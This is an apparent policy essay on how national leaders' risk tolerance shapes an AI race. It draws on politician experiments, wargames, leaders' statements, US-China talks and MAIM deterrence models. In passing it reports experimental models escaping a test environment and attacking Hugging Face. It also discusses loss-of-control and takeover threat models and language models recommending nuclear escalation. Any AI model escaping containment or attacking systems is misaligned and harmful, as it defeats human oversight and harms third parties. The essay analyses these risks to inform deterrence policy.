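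Participants who reasoned more strategically were also more willing to join a hypothetical trade agreement. Hafner-Burton and her co-authors had designed the trade problem so that a country gained most by joining if others joined and complied, so the result is encouraging for AI agreements with similar incentives. In a race where restraint would not stop the rival, a player who thinks several moves ahead may realize sooner that the rival will build the AI, and so start first.

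Experienced policymakers may also refuse agreements that would leave them better off. In some bargaining experiments, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. UC San Diego's *Seasoned policymakers drive the fairest bargain of all* reports that policymakers rejected low offers more often than the general public, and that those with the most years in office were the most likely to reject them. Policymakers also made more equal offers to one another, seemingly because they expected low ones to be rejected. A state that is behind in AI might likewise refuse a tenth of the benefits as insulting, even if the alternative is a race it expects to lose. Fearon's bargaining range assumes instead that a state will accept any share worth more to it than fighting.

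### Elections and overconfidence

Gambling for resurrection implies that politicians in danger of losing their seats should take more risks than secure ones. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior*, tested how politicians' electoral prospects were related to their answers to the disease problem. They asked members of parliament in the same three countries how likely they were to be re-elected, and measured overconfidence as the difference between these answers and how safe their seats looked from the last election.

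Politicians put their chances of re-election at about 74% on average, well above what past results suggested. Those who overestimated their chances most were more likely to choose the gamble, while the actual safety of their seats had no clear relationship with risk-taking. In one model in *Online Appendix for “Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior”*, 20 extra percentage points of overconfidence would raise a 50% chance of gambling to about 61%. With only 139 politicians, the true increase could be anywhere from close to zero to 20 points. When Sheffer and Loewen judged the safety of a seat by whether the politician later won it, the link between overconfidence and gambling was no longer statistically significant.

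This is weak evidence against gambling for resurrection, because the questionnaire asked about saving people from a disease, which would not help any politician stay in office. The desperate rulers Goemans studied gambled on wars that might keep them in power. A fairer test would tell politicians that the risky programme was their only hope of winning the next election.

Overconfidence could affect a leader's estimate of the danger more than the level of risk he will accept. A leader who accepts up to a 40% risk of catastrophe will build an AI with a 50% risk if he believes the risk is only 30%. *Electoral Overoptimism among Political Elites* (2025) found that Swedish local politicians substantially overestimated their parties' chances of gaining office, and it argues that party leaders should be especially prone to this. It is unknown whether people who are too optimistic about elections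 are also too optimistic about AI.

Public scrutiny does not reliably make politicians cautious either. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen found that reminding 440 American local politicians of their accountability to voters increased risk-taking among those who wanted to run again. A similar reminder had no clear effect on the members of parliament in the three-country study.

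### A loan programme that lost money

Leaders may also continue a failing AI project because of what they have already spent on it. Sheffer and colleagues asked 382 members of parliament to imagine that a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and had got back either $450 million or $300 million. The department in charge wanted another $100 million. About 84% of politicians supported the extra spending, compared with 71% of citizens, and these samples were large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

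Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to spend more because of money already lost. Two details support that interpretation less well. If politicians were trying to recover a loss, a larger loss should have made them keener to spend, but support was 86% after a loss of $50 million and 81% after a loss of $200 million. The department also predicted that the new money would pay for itself and recover the entire loss, so anyone who believed the prediction should have voted yes.

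The politicians may simply have trusted officials who had already been wrong once. The same trust would be dangerous in an AI project whose engineers kept promising that one more round of work would fix its faults.

### Advisers are not always a brake

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reported three large experiments in which small groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that make people more hawkish, including gambling to avoid losses. Kertzer, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that discussion among advisers was therefore unlikely to curb Vladimir Putin's willingness to take further risks after the invasion of Ukraine went badly.

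The experiments also weaken the objection that prospect theory describes individuals while governments decide in groups, because these groups had the same bias as their members. But real advisers, unlike the participants, have careers to protect, know things the leader doesn't, and may control the money or soldiers needed to carry out the decision. Speer, for example, obstructed Hitler's demolition orders by using his power as armaments minister rather than by persuading him.

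The members of a government may also like risk more than the people they govern. *Reluctant to Reform?* (Thomas, Heß and Wagner, 2017) surveyed the German public, 175 members of the Bundestag and 106 ministry officials, and described both politicians and officials as risk-loving. People who like risk in general are not necessarily willing to risk extinction, but the finding gives little reason to expect such politicians and officials to be more cautious than their leader.

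### When officials played nuclear war

Wargames put people in a developing crisis with opponents who respond. During the Cold War, senior American officials took part in many games in which they could order nuclear attacks. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records to study why they generally chose not to. The players feared nuclear retaliation and damage to their reputations, and often thought conventional weapons would work better. In 1961 the brinkmanship theorist Thomas Schelling ran games about a crisis over Berlin, and the organisers were struck by how hard it was to get the players to fight at all.

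Only part of this restraint would carry over to AI, most of all the fear of retaliation by rivals. Nuclear weapons had a terrible reputation by the 1960s, but ordering a large training run may make a leader look modern and ambitious. Officers could achieve many of their aims with conventional weapons, whereas a leader who wants supremacy may see no substitute for superintelligence.

Proud Prophet, a large Pentagon exercise in 1983, ended much worse. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part. Paul Bracken, a scholar who was involved, recalls that the players followed existing American strategy until the war became an all-out nuclear exchange that killed half a billion people. The plans called for escalation, so nobody had to be unusually reckless to reach this outcome.

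Fred Kaplan describes a more recent pair of games in *The Bomb* (2020). Late in Barack Obama's presidency, two groups of officials considered the same scenario, in which Russia invades a Baltic country and fires a small nuclear weapon at NATO forces. The deputies of the main departments decided to respond without nuclear weapons. The cabinet members they worked for decided to fire a nuclear weapon at Belarus, which had played no part in the attack. Both groups served the same president and had access to the same intelligence agencies, so the choice of participants seems to have mattered a great deal. Two games are too few to show whether seniority was the reason.

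Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran one crisis wargame repeatedly, as an experiment, with 580 players. Teams led an imaginary country in a dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour. The researchers varied whether a team had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable. The games gave little support to many strategists' fear that a vulnerable team would fire its weapons before it lost them. The greater danger came from teams that were confident they could hack the enemy, because this confidence encouraged them to attack its nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to hand launch authority to subordinates or machines.

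Under MAIM, a state that behaved like these teams might use sabotage too freely if it was certain of success, and its target might respond by removing human checks on its AI project. A little doubt on both sides about whether sabotage would work could be safer, although too much would weaken deterrence.

### Games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the future of AI in which teams represent governments and technology companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between teams were destabilising, and avoiding a catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cyberattacks played a large part, and unexpected crises sometimes completely changed the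 course of a game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew these conclusions from the experience of the people who ran the games. Their account shows that players can find ways to cooperate and describes some of the ways cooperation breaks down, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often leaders would race. The players were also not heads of government, and people who give up a day for an exercise about AI probably take its dangers more seriously than many politicians do.

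In Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's exercises on advanced AI, players act as the president's senior advisers during a wave of cyberattacks, without knowing whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own is responsible. Their preferred response depended on whom they blamed. The exercise begins after the dangerous AI exists, so it cannot show whether the players would have built it. But it suggests that a government might mistake a loss of control over AI for an enemy attack, and retaliate against a rival that was also in danger.

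The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 story about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. The story has one ending in which the leading company slows down and another in which it does not. The exercises helped the writers imagine how people might behave, but the writers chose both endings, so neither measures what players did.

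The rules of an AI game can determine much of its outcome. Ambitious players will race to build superintelligence if the first team to do so wins the world, but they have more reason to stop if the rules include reliable inspections. In the example based on Tan's model, even a 10% chance that restraint would stop the rival made a state much less ready to deploy its AI. Adding or removing inspections may change a game in a similar way.

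Running one game many times with different rules would separate the players' attitudes from the designer's assumptions. For example, researchers could tell half of the teams that their leader faces a coup within a year and keep everything else the same. If the threat of a coup raised the share of games with a race from 40% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 100 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At Intelligence Rising's average of about 11 games a year, the experiment would take more than 17 years.

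Language models can play thousands of games in a day, but their choices are evidence about the advice leaders may receive, not about what leaders would do. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested several models on foreign policy crises. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and that the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. In a follow-up study of nuclear decisions, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. Several of these models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to today's systems. But a leader who already wants to take a risk could ask several models for advice and choose the answer that supports him.

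### What a player has to lose

Nobody dies in a wargame, and it is hard to know which way this distorts the results. Players may gamble because they will go home afterwards, or they may hold back because their colleagues are watching and starting a nuclear war, even in a game, could hurt their careers. Paying people according to their choices makes small gambles more realistic, but Hafner-Burton notes that many officials cannot accept the payments researchers usually offer. No payment could reproduce the stakes for a leader who might rule the world or be shot after a coup.

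Heads of government rarely play in wargames, partly because their choices would be valuable intelligence. In Ivy League, a Pentagon rehearsal of nuclear war in 1982, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president while Ronald Reagan watched some of the exercise. This kept Reagan's intentions secret from the staff and from anyone they might tell.

The politicians who take part are volunteers, mostly from democracies, and may not be typical of even their own parliaments. In Canada, Conservatives held 54% of the seats but made up only about a third of the politicians interviewed in 2014. Hafner-Burton and her colleagues spent almost two years recruiting their American elites through personal contacts. No comparable experiment has tested a dictator's inner circle, where a wrong answer might endanger the person giving it.

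These experiments mainly compare averages, so even a perfect sample might not reveal the leaders who matter most. Suppose one politician in twenty would accept almost any risk for supremacy. The 154 members of parliament in the disease experiment would then include about eight such people. If all eight gambled where an ordinary politician would have chosen the safe programme, the share of gamblers would rise by only about five percentage points, which is less than the study's margin of error.

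## What national leaders say about winning AI, and what they do

The few people who could order a country to build superintelligence do not take part in experiments, but they often talk about AI. Their statements can tell us four things about their views that matter to the accepted-risk formula. A leader who says that winning AI will bring enormous power puts a high value on supremacy. One who dreads a rival's victory puts a low value on holding back. One who dismisses the danger thinks catastrophe is improbable. Only a leader who admits a serious chance of catastrophe and still wants to go ahead is openly willing to take a known risk.

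| Speaker | Date | Statement | What it mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin | September 2017 | Whoever leads in AI will rule the world | High value on winning |
| Putin | November 2023 | Foreign dominance of AI in Russia would be dangerous | Fear of losing |
| J. D. Vance | May 2025 | If only America pauses, it may end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI | Fear of losing |
| Donald Trump | July 2025 | America must have "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance | High value on winning |
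| Scott Bessent | 8 September 2026 | America can't pause because China won't | Fear of losing |
| Chen Yixin | 13 September 2026 | AI is the main battleground of technological competition | Fear of losing |
| Trump | 13 September 2026 | "Whoever wins AI wins", and critics warn of "things that won't happen" | High value on winning, and disbelief |
| Trump | 14 September 2026 | The idea that AI will take over is a hoax | Disbelief |
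| Xi Jinping | September and November 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Concern about the danger |

Nobody in the table says that they would accept a serious risk of losing control in order to win.

### Putin's prize

Putin made his remark to schoolchildren on the first day of term in 2017, and it is probably the most quoted sentence about AI from any head of state. He was describing how large he thought the prize was. In the same talk he said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, that nobody should have a monopoly on it, and that Russia would share what it learned. People often take the remark as a declaration of intent, but it doesn't show how much risk he would run to get the prize.

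Putin's later remarks have been more defensive. In 2023 he complained that Western AI systems ignored Russian culture, and in 2025 he described Russian-built language models as a matter of national sovereignty. Russia has few advanced chips and no leading AI company, so it has more reason to fear dependence on others than to hope for supremacy.

### Winning and disbelief in Washington

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. It also proposes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and states that even their developers understand them poorly. Placing a high value on winning can therefore coexist with some belief in the danger, at least in a document that many officials helped write.

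Trump's own words are less balanced. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A reporter asked Trump about this the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He accepted that AI needed some regulation, but said that the warnings came from "negative forces" and that winning would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The following Monday he went further in six posts on his social network. He compared fear of an AI takeover to the investigation of his links with Russia, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (RTL Today, 2026, *'I am the hoax buster'*).

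This is disbelief, which has different consequences from risk acceptance. Suppose one leader would accept up to a 20% risk of catastrophe but thinks the risk is 1%, and another would accept up to 80% and thinks it is 50%. Both would build the AI. If tests then persuaded both that the risk is 50%, the first would stop and the second would carry on. But while the first believes the risk is 1%, nothing he says or does reveals that his limit is 20%. Similarly, Trump's posts show that he thinks the danger is small, or wants the public to think so, but they don't show what he would do if he changed his mind.

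Trump might be hard to persuade of the danger. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) argues that he has come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. If so, his wish to win is shaping his estimate of the danger, and evidence will affect him less than it would a leader who is merely misinformed. He already had some striking evidence when he wrote his posts, because OpenAI had reported that experimental models escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code.

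His tone did change that autumn. On 4 October he created an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that the bad elements of AI needed careful management, but Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) also quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation". These remarks suggest that he no longer completely dismissed the danger. He may also have been responding to voters, since AI had become a major issue in the midterm elections.

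Other American officials talk more about losing. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That May, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. Of the statements in the table, this comes closest to accepting a known risk. Vance took the danger seriously enough to consider a pause, and gave a reason why America might not be able to risk one. But he did not say how large he thought the danger was, or that he would refuse to pause.

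Treasury Secretary Bessent was firmer. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the race models, this means he puts the chance that China would respond to American restraint with its own at about zero. A leader of any temperament who agreed with him would have a strong reason to race.

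### What Beijing means by control

Chinese leaders rarely speak of winning. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to pursue self-reliance in AI and concentrate on applications, and he called both the opportunities and the risks unprecedented. A national plan that August set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-sponsored international body, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and always under human control. He repeated the call for human control in Washington in September and, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), in Shenzhen in November.

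These phrases do not always refer to humans losing control of AI. Chinese officials have long used "secure and controllable" for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and the party also wants control over what chatbots tell its citizens. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found that "loss of control" has many meanings in China. But some Chinese documents clearly describe the risk that concerns Western researchers. The AI safety framework that a national standards committee published in 2024 includes the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.

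The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to care about AI risk, because an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The center thinks Beijing probably worries most about an American company releasing a dangerous model under pressure from competitors and investors. The center is inferring what party leaders think, but Chen, the state security minister, wrote something similar in September. He warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order in China, and named two American models with advanced hacking abilities.

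### Why nobody says it

Company heads have spoken more frankly about the risks of AI than politicians have. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would go very badly at about 25%, while his company was building it, and Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. National leaders have less to gain from this frankness. A president who admitted to running a one-in-four risk of disaster would alarm voters, markets and allies, and could instead defend the same policy by calling the danger a hoax or blaming China. A leader who boasted of accepting an AI catastrophe would mostly frighten people at home, whereas those who boasted that they could survive a nuclear war hoped to frighten an enemy.

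The lack of such statements is therefore poor evidence that leaders are cautious. But without them, any claim that a particular leader would knowingly gamble with human survival has to be inferred from something other than the leader's public words.

### What the American government has done

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The government has not announced one, and private companies still build America's leading models. In November 2025 the government launched the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project, but that programme is for using AI in scientific research.

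In June 2026 the administration put limits on those companies. An executive order on 2 June created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Anthropic withdrawal came three months before the president called fears of AI a hoax.

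This conduct shows that American officials took some dangers seriously, but probably not loss of control. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from the wrong people. According to the Center for American Progress, the agenda Bessent previewed at a G20 finance meeting in late August reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The restrictions also applied to releasing models, but loss of control could begin inside the company during training. A government that wanted supremacy could keep its best models off the market and go on improving them in secret.

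Some of Washington's other decisions make little sense for a government bent on supremacy. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. After American technology companies objected to restrictions on Chinese models that anyone can download, the administration exempted those models from the June framework, so they face fewer limits in the United States than American models do. Commercial interests seem to have prevailed in both cases. But chip policy keeps changing, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the export rules again just before Trump met Xi in November.

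### The talks of September and November

The two governments planned to discuss AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, although one report denied this. Chinese state television said the talks had to distinguish genuine security threats from competition, and that any rules had to bind American companies too. Officials did discuss AI during trade consultations the weekend before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

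The Center for American Progress had proposed five results:

- an emergency line for AI incidents
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on slowing the most advanced development
- an agreement to publish research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by the presidents

The summit produced the emergency line and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for a call. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

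The two sides used different names for the subject. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all of the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". When Trump promises to speed up super intelligence, he may mean ordinary chatbots and data centres. An intelligence service that translated the phrase literally could mistake an industrial policy for an attempt to gain supremacy.

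In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into its definition. They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers military use of AI and would not stop either country from building a system that its engineers could not control.

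A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to an emergency line, and the line is useful even to a government that intends to race, so the agreement reveals little about either leader. The line could still prevent a war if one country's AI escaped and the other mistook the damage for an attack. An agreement to delay a large training run would have been better evidence of restraint, because both sides would have had to give up something they wanted.

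### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing the United States to superintelligence. They see no public sign of such an effort, and none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. China's policy documents are mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Its companies also give away many of their best models, which does not fit well with seeking a lasting lead.

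Each of these facts has another explanation. A country that is behind and short of chips gains from giving models away, because free models reduce what the leading country can earn from its advantage. It also gains from calling for cooperation, which might slow the leading country down. Widespread use of AI brings in money and data that would help in a later race. A secret project, if China had one, would not appear in its policy documents.

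Some Chinese companies do talk about the goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company aims to build artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence. The party could adopt their ambition quickly, since it has far more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones. The public evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that China's leaders have not declared superintelligence a national goal. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they thought an American company was about to reach it.

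### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree and point to the technology industry, which benefits if the government fears China more than it fears AI. They compare the industry to earlier lobbies that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. They worry most that the story could come true, because China may feel forced to race if it hears often enough that America is racing against it.

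Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows when words could have this effect. With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. If a speech about American dominance cut Chinese leaders' estimate of that chance from 15% to 10%, they should switch to building, but if it cut the estimate from 60% to 40%, they should still hold back. Race talk is therefore most dangerous when trust is already low, as it is now. But Chinese leaders can also watch American chip controls and data centres, and they probably learn more from those than from speeches.

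Others argue that the contest is real and American politicians are only describing it. In 2017, before most of the current American talk, China published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that Trump is right about the stakes and that China would benefit from a slowdown. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful argument in 2024, that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety, while a country in a close race could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leading government wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that Trump's does.

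Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "race" for two contests, one over chips, markets, military uses and hacking tools, and the other over superintelligence. The United States and China are plainly competing in the first, and a country that stopped developing all AI would be at a serious disadvantage. Neither government has openly committed itself to building superintelligence. If China is not pursuing it, the United States could delay the riskiest step, letting AI take over AI research, and lose much less than opponents of a slowdown suggest. Those opponents are right about the loss if China is pursuing superintelligence in secret, but both countries would still be ruined if either lost control of it.

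Each side also suspects that the proposed slowdown is a trick to benefit the other. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump said a slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media called the same proposal an American plan to contain China. A slowdown cannot shift the balance of power in both directions, so at least one side is wrong about who would gain. Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is also untested, because as far as outsiders know, neither government has offered the other a pause that both could verify.

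## Designing AI deterrence for leaders who accept high risks

A government can't tell from speeches or profiles how much risk a rival leader would accept, so to deter the rival's AI project it needs measures that work on several kinds of leader. It can try to change the project's chance of success, what the leader would gain from success, the value of holding back, what the leader would lose by trying, or the leader's beliefs about the danger. Some of these measures strengthen one another, and others cancel each other out.

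### What happens to a leader whose project fails

The basic formula for the accepted-risk threshold assumes that nobody stops the project. Suppose instead that rivals stop it with probability d, which leaves the leader in a position worth U(X). The leader will then try if

d × U(X) + (1 − d) × [(1 − p) × U(S) + p × U(C)] > U(Q)

The table shows the highest risk of catastrophe that the leader who expects subjugation would accept under different policies. This leader values supremacy at 1, holding back at 0.1 and catastrophe at 0. The last column is for a risk-acceptant leader, whose utilities are the squares of these values. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any real leader.

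| Policy | Risk-neutral leader | Risk-acceptant leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Denial: rivals stop 90% of attempts and leave the leader at 0.05 | 45% | 92% |
| Assurance: holding back is now worth 0.6 | 40% | 64% |
| Both, with 0.5 for a leader whose project rivals stop | No risk | No risk |

Denial alone barely affects the risk-acceptant leader, because to this leader a one-in-ten chance of supremacy is worth 0.1 and the present position only 0.01. Rivals would have to stop 99 attempts in 100 to lower the threshold to about 25%. With both policies, even a perfectly safe AI would not be worth attempting. For the risk-neutral leader, an attempt would be worth 0.55 and holding back 0.6.

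That result depends on the gap between 0.6 and 0.5. If a leader whose project failed ended up no worse off than one who had held back, denial would not change the threshold, however reliable it was. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made this objection to MAIM in 2025, pointing out that a state that gives up an AI project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so it may as well try. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that denial does little to discourage an act that a state loses little by attempting, even if the act is very unlikely to succeed.

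Trying to gain supremacy through AI would be expensive if, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the builder had to spend heavily on protection. They also want states to tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, especially fully automated AI research, so that a determined rival has a reason to choose safer ones. This approach is well suited to a leader who wants powerful AI and does not much care how it is built, but less so to one who thinks only the dangerous methods will produce supremacy in time.

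### The chance of success

Denial can prevent a catastrophe even when it does not deter. If rivals stop 90% of attempts and each project they fail to stop has a 50% chance of catastrophe, each attempt carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. But an undeterred leader can try again, and after ten attempts there is a 65% chance that rivals have failed to stop at least one.

Stopping 90% of attempts is also hard. Rivals would need, for example, to detect 95% of projects and disable 95% of those they detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique, worries that automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a slower process, but suggest that states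 could agree on earlier red lines if that expectation proved wrong.

Limits on advanced chips would slow a project and keep it large enough to detect, but probably not forever. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites will eventually remove the need for huge data centres. In the example with both policies, the risk-neutral leader accepts no risk as long as rivals stop at least 80% of attempts. If hidden projects cut that rate to 50%, the leader accepts a risk of up to 30%.

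Inspections could keep the rate high, but many experts doubt that states would allow them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look so alike that inspectors thorough enough to tell them apart would learn military and industrial secrets. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) likewise calls it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It also argues that China, which is behind, would gain by slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up its own work.

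These objections are strongest against a ban on military AI. A limit on the largest training runs would apply to both civilian and military projects, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Inspectors would still need some idea of what the chips were doing, which could expose secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja point to early work on verifying where chips are and on using AI to inspect data centres. They doubt that states will hurry to adopt such methods without the pressure of a sabotage threat.

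States might not carry out the threat. The RAND critics doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the state building the AI could deter the saboteur. They note that the United States indicated in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

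Bold leaders on both sides would make MAIM much more dangerous. Delaney's original probabilities give about a 17% chance that China sees the threat and attacks but the United States refuses to back down. Suppose a bold Chinese leader raises the chance of an attack from 60% to 90%, and a bold American leader lowers the chance of backing down from 60% to 20%. The 17% then rises to about 50%, and the chance that MAIM works as intended falls from 25% to 13%. Delaney points out that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, so 50% is probably too high.

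### The prize

A government can also make it harder to gain supremacy with a superintelligence, for instance by protecting its power grids, communications and nuclear forces. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes the related argument that a resilient country could lose the early race and pull ahead later.

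If such measures reduced the value of supremacy from 1 to 0.7, a comfortable leader who values holding back at 0.6 would accept only a 14% risk instead of 40%. The leader who expects subjugation would still accept an 86% risk. Resilience therefore best deters leaders who already have something to lose. It may do little if a rival's superintelligence escapes control, because defences built against a hostile state might not hold against an AI that attacks everyone.

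Resilience can mean protecting society or protecting an AI project. Securing the power grid helps a country stop a rival's gamble by making the rival's superintelligence less useful for conquest, while hiding and hardening a data centre makes its owner's gamble harder to stop by sabotage. Mazarr recommends both kinds of protection. Delaney lists protecting the project among the policies for people who favour an American race over MAIM. For those who favour MAIM, his policies include putting data centres in remote places and leaving them less than fully secure.

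Sharing the prize is another way to reduce the incentive to race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan suggests a treaty version of the "windfall clause", an arrangement for redistributing the profits of advanced AI. The share that the loser would need is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the earlier example, where the AI costs 10 to build and has an even chance of staying under control, the loser needs a share of 49.5% if the damage D is 1,000, and 49.95% if it is 10,000. Only an equal or nearly equal split is enough, and a dominance-seeking leader would see even an equal split as losing half the world.

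The winner would also have to keep the promise after gaining the power to break it. Delaney suggests that developers could train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. Rivals would have to inspect the AI closely to trust the safeguard, which would be useless if the developers had lost control of the AI.

An easier measure, which Mueller recommends, is for the country in the lead not to exaggerate the military power that advanced AI will bring. He recognises, though, that companies seeking investment have good reason to exaggerate it.

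### The value of holding back

Mazarr would replace MAIM's threats with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. He thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither side will face a single moment when it must act or submit. He also wants the United States to stay close to the front in AI, monitor rival programmes and refrain from using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. He calls the combination Resilient Equilibrium.

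If the promises worked perfectly, the leader who expects subjugation would value holding back at 0.6 and accept at most a 40% risk, down from 90%. If distrust kept that value at 0.3, the threshold would be 70%. Mazarr admits that trust is too low for promises alone to solve the problem. A blanket promise not to attack AI programmes also gives up denial, which the example needed to bring the threshold to zero. It would be better for the state to promise only that it won't harm a rival that holds back, and to stay ready to stop one that doesn't.

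Promises of benefits have the same credibility problem as threats. Mueller says they work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well, because both sides then have a reason to keep the bargain. Access to chips or the best AI models could work this way. A single large payment would be less useful, since a leader could take it and resume the project.

A leader who fears a coup more than a foreign enemy may care less about the state's security than about a safe retirement. Foreign governments can offer asylum, but they cannot guarantee that the leader will reach it. They can at least refrain from demanding regime change, which would make the danger worse. Levy recounts that the deterrence scholar Alexander George thought such demands stretched coercive diplomacy to its limits. A leader would give up far less by agreeing to halt one training run.

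### The cost of trying

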